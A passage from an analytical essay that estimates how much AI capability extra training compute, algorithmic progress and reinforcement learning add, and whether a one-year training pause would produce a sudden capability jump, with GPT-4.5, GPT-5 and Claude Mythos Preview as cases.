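This produces an S-shaped curve. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a gain of 0.4 capability units would raise a score from 50 to 60 percent. The same gain would raise GPT-4's predicted score only from 83 to 88 percent, because GPT-4 is already near the top of the curve. An equal gain in capability can therefore raise scores by different amounts on different benchmarks.

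### What ten times the compute is worth

Among models trained with the same methods and data, Ho and colleagues found that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

gain in capability = *k* × ln(ratio of training compute)

The average *k* for three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × 2.30 = 0.39 units. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.39 units is 8.4 months of progress at that rate. Across the three generations, *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which gives 6 to 10 months. Each value comes from only four models, all older than today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

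Another way to get the answer is through effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three to six times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold to 30-fold. The time it takes to grow tenfold is then:

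ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 0.85 years, or ln 10 ÷ ln 30 = 0.68 years

That is 10 or 8 months of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the same capability scale, has risen by about 15 points a year, so this progress equals 10 to 13 points on the index. The two methods aren't fully independent, because the sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress is based on *k*.

### The uncertainty in algorithmic progress

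Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to three or four times a year. The Epoch AI essay gives a guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025.

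| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | What ten times the compute is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 12 months |
| 3× | 15× | 10 months |
| 6× | 30× | 8 months |
| 10× | 50× | 7 months |
| 60× | 300× | 5 months |

A larger run is worth fewer months of progress when algorithms improve faster, because developers would have reached the same capability sooner without it. But even raising the algorithmic gain from 2x to 60x a year only reduces the value of a tenfold larger run from 12 months to 5.

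The highest estimates probably overstate progress at the frontier. They measure how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Later developers can train small models on the output of a stronger one, but the first developer to reach a new level has no stronger model to learn from. DistilBERT, an early small model trained this way, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

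The data also have a bias whose direction is uncertain. *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* explains that the usual methods underestimate algorithmic progress if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, and overestimate it if those developers use less compute than their competitors.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Mythos

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by less than expected. Epoch AI's central figures for its cluster and training time imply about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30 percent utilization, or 20 times as much as GPT-4. According to the formula, the extra compute alone should have added 0.50 units. The actual difference was 0.49, with no additional gain from two years of better algorithms. Either the run was smaller than estimated, or OpenAI got less from the extra compute than the Llama results suggest.

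The overall score also doesn't show differences between skills. Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet GPT-4.5 has the higher overall score, 2.09 compared with 1.97.

GPT-5 followed about six months later and scored 2.65. With unchanged algorithms, this gain of 0.56 units would have taken about 28 times as much compute, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the lower compute use to reinforcement learning for reasoning, which let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training achieve what previously took $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later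 training.

OpenAI's projected spending on R&D computing for 2025 was about $9 billion, nearly double that of 2024, so the experiments behind the final run probably grew even though the run itself shrank. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but lacked the time, experiments and training data to do it before its competitors moved ahead. A pause would give every developer more time to prepare such a run.

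Grok 4 shows how much a model's capability depends on who trains it. It scored 2.51, the same as OpenAI's o3, although it used at least eight times as much compute.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, supports a larger role for compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online analysis, credits much of the model's jump in capability to larger or better pretraining. It speculates that the run took around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's total computing supply, and warns that Anthropic may have optimized more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would exaggerate the jump. A reader of the analysis quoted Anthropic as saying that its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend. That would make sense if Mythos owed its lead to its size, but without a firm compute figure, the case can't confirm how much capability extra compute adds.

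### Returns to reinforcement learning and inference

A developer could spend the extra compute on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining, but the returns may be lower. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. Letting a model reason 100 times as long typically raised its score on a mathematics competition from 20 to 80 percent. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training compute. At that rate, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by *r* raises scores as much as multiplying the length of the model's reasoning by the square root of *r*.

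Developers could nevertheless scale up reinforcement learning at first with little extra total compute, because they had used so little of it. In Ord's example, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. But a chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, a developer with ten times the total compute could do 19 times as much reinforcement learning if pretraining stayed the same. The benefit would be the same as letting the old model reason 4.4 times as long.

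Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning is often the better use of compute, but considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable because it comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on their compute axes, and because better algorithms can make the returns much steeper.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measured these returns in experiments that took over 400,000 GPU-hours. As training compute increased, the share of problems a model solved rose along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling that depended on the training method. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. A developer with a poor method could therefore gain very little from ten times as much compute once its model was near the ceiling.

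More reinforcement learning may also improve only some skills. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Training often made a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. One reason may be that the trained model used fewer strategies per problem, an average of 2.7 compared with 3.2 before training.

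The effect was different where the original model rarely succeeded. On a planning task called BoxNet, one model's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 attempts. The models had 12 and 14 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

### Algorithms during a pause

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms add about 0.3 capability units a year at a fixed level of training compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The table shows the gains from several runs after a one-year pause in which chip sales keep growing, with 0.3 units added to the gain from compute. The months show how long the same gain would take at the recent rate of progress.

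| First run after the pause | Compute compared with the last run | Gain from compute alone | Gain with a year of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest projected site | 4.1× | 0.24 (5 months) | 0.54 (12 months) |
| Google, half of its own use | 18× | 0.49 (11 months) | 0.79 (17 months) |
| Five largest American developers | 34× | 0.59 (13 months) | 0.89 (19 months) |
| For comparison: no pause | 5× | 0.27 (6 months) | 0.57 (12 months) |

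If algorithms kept improving at this rate, a developer using the largest site would almost catch up with where it would have been without a pause. If algorithms stopped improving, the developer would remain about seven months behind. But the estimate of 0.3 units comes from years in which training runs were growing, so it may not hold when they stop growing.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that progress depends on larger runs. Earlier research had found that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that other improvements described in the literature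 add less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

They then compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI. Much of the progress that researchers had credited to new algorithms may therefore have come from one design whose advantage grew with the size of training runs. If so, this kind of progress would stop during a pause. However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and applying the result to modern training means extrapolating to runs about a million times larger.

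Large runs also show which ideas work at scale. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* also argued that most past innovations would not have happened without cheaper computing, because researchers find them by trial and error.

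The results from Khatri and colleagues suggest that researchers can learn a lot from smaller runs. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones, but this was usually visible early in the training curve. The researchers accurately predicted the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run using only the first half, though predicting a frontier run from a permitted experiment would require a much longer extrapolation. Improving training data may depend even less on large runs, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress.

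Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test how easily AI companies can replace research compute with researchers' work. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and 0 when more of one is useless without more of the other. The estimate was 2.58 in a model that counts all research compute equally, but about zero in a model where experiments must keep up with the size of frontier runs.

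Twenty-seven observations are too few to determine which model is right. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training, but Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024.

Even under the pessimistic model, algorithms could keep improving during a pause. The model measures the supply of experiments as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier run. If frontier runs stopped growing while research compute grew 2.6-fold, developers could do 2.6 times as many experiments of nearly frontier size. The outcome would therefore depend on whether the pause allowed experiments that large. If it allowed only small ones, the doubts about small-scale results would matter much more.

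### Many copies or many experiments

The chips that accumulate during a pause could also run existing models. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of copies a company can run is:

copies = algorithmic efficiency × inference compute ÷ compute needed per copy

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using a model at a given level of capability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.35-fold of that, which leaves 3.7-fold to 7.4-fold for software. If the running stock of chips also grew 2.6-fold in a year, developers could do 10 to 19 times as much work at the same level of capability. But much of the software gain comes from training smaller models to match older ones, so a pause that stopped this training would shrink that gain.

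If the copies worked on AI research, they could speed up progress without a larger model, depending on how much of the research they can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between getting more AI research work from each unit of compute and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. More copies help only with the first. For example, if people still had to do a fifth of the work at their present speed, even unlimited copies could make the research at most five times as fast. A larger model could raise that limit by taking over some of the remaining fifth.

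Research also needs compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labor, experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks, so if one is relieved, another may still limit progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at a leading laboratory about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

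Developers could divide their chips among experiments instead of using them for one large run. The 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP available at the largest projected site would be enough for a thousand experiments of 10²⁵ FLOP, each half the size of GPT-4's training run. If those experiments made training six times as efficient, they would help more than making the run four times as large. A developer would still need a new training run to put the results into a model.

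### A sudden step or a gradual one

The best reason to fear a sudden step is that the first model to show a dangerous skill may already be very good at it, before developers have safeguards ready. Anthropic considered the increase in Mythos Preview's capabilities large enough to withhold the model from general release. It gave a limited group of partners access for defensive security work, as part of an initiative that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts at over $100 million. After a pause, several developers might reach a new level at the same time, and each would have less freedom to delay its release.

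The best argument on the other side is that danger depends on the level of capability, and gradual progress can reach the same level. If no single step looks alarming, developers and governments may never find a reason to stop. A large step at a known date gives them a deadline for preparing tests, security and rules. It is also easier to notice than a change in the pace of gradual progress. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method took two to three months to detect a doubling in the speed of progress, and it raised false alarms 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed.

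The Mythos case supports both arguments. Skeptics cited by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. This could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that defenders had made good use of the time before similar models became widely available.

A year's pause would probably lead to a larger jump in capability than any so far, though not by a wide margin. Among the notable models that Ho and colleagues list, the largest jump from one leading model to the next was about 0.35 units, in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A run at the largest projected site, with algorithms improved for a year, would add about 0.54. After three years of growing chip sales and improving algorithms, a joint run by the five largest American developers would add about 1.8, about five times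 that jump.
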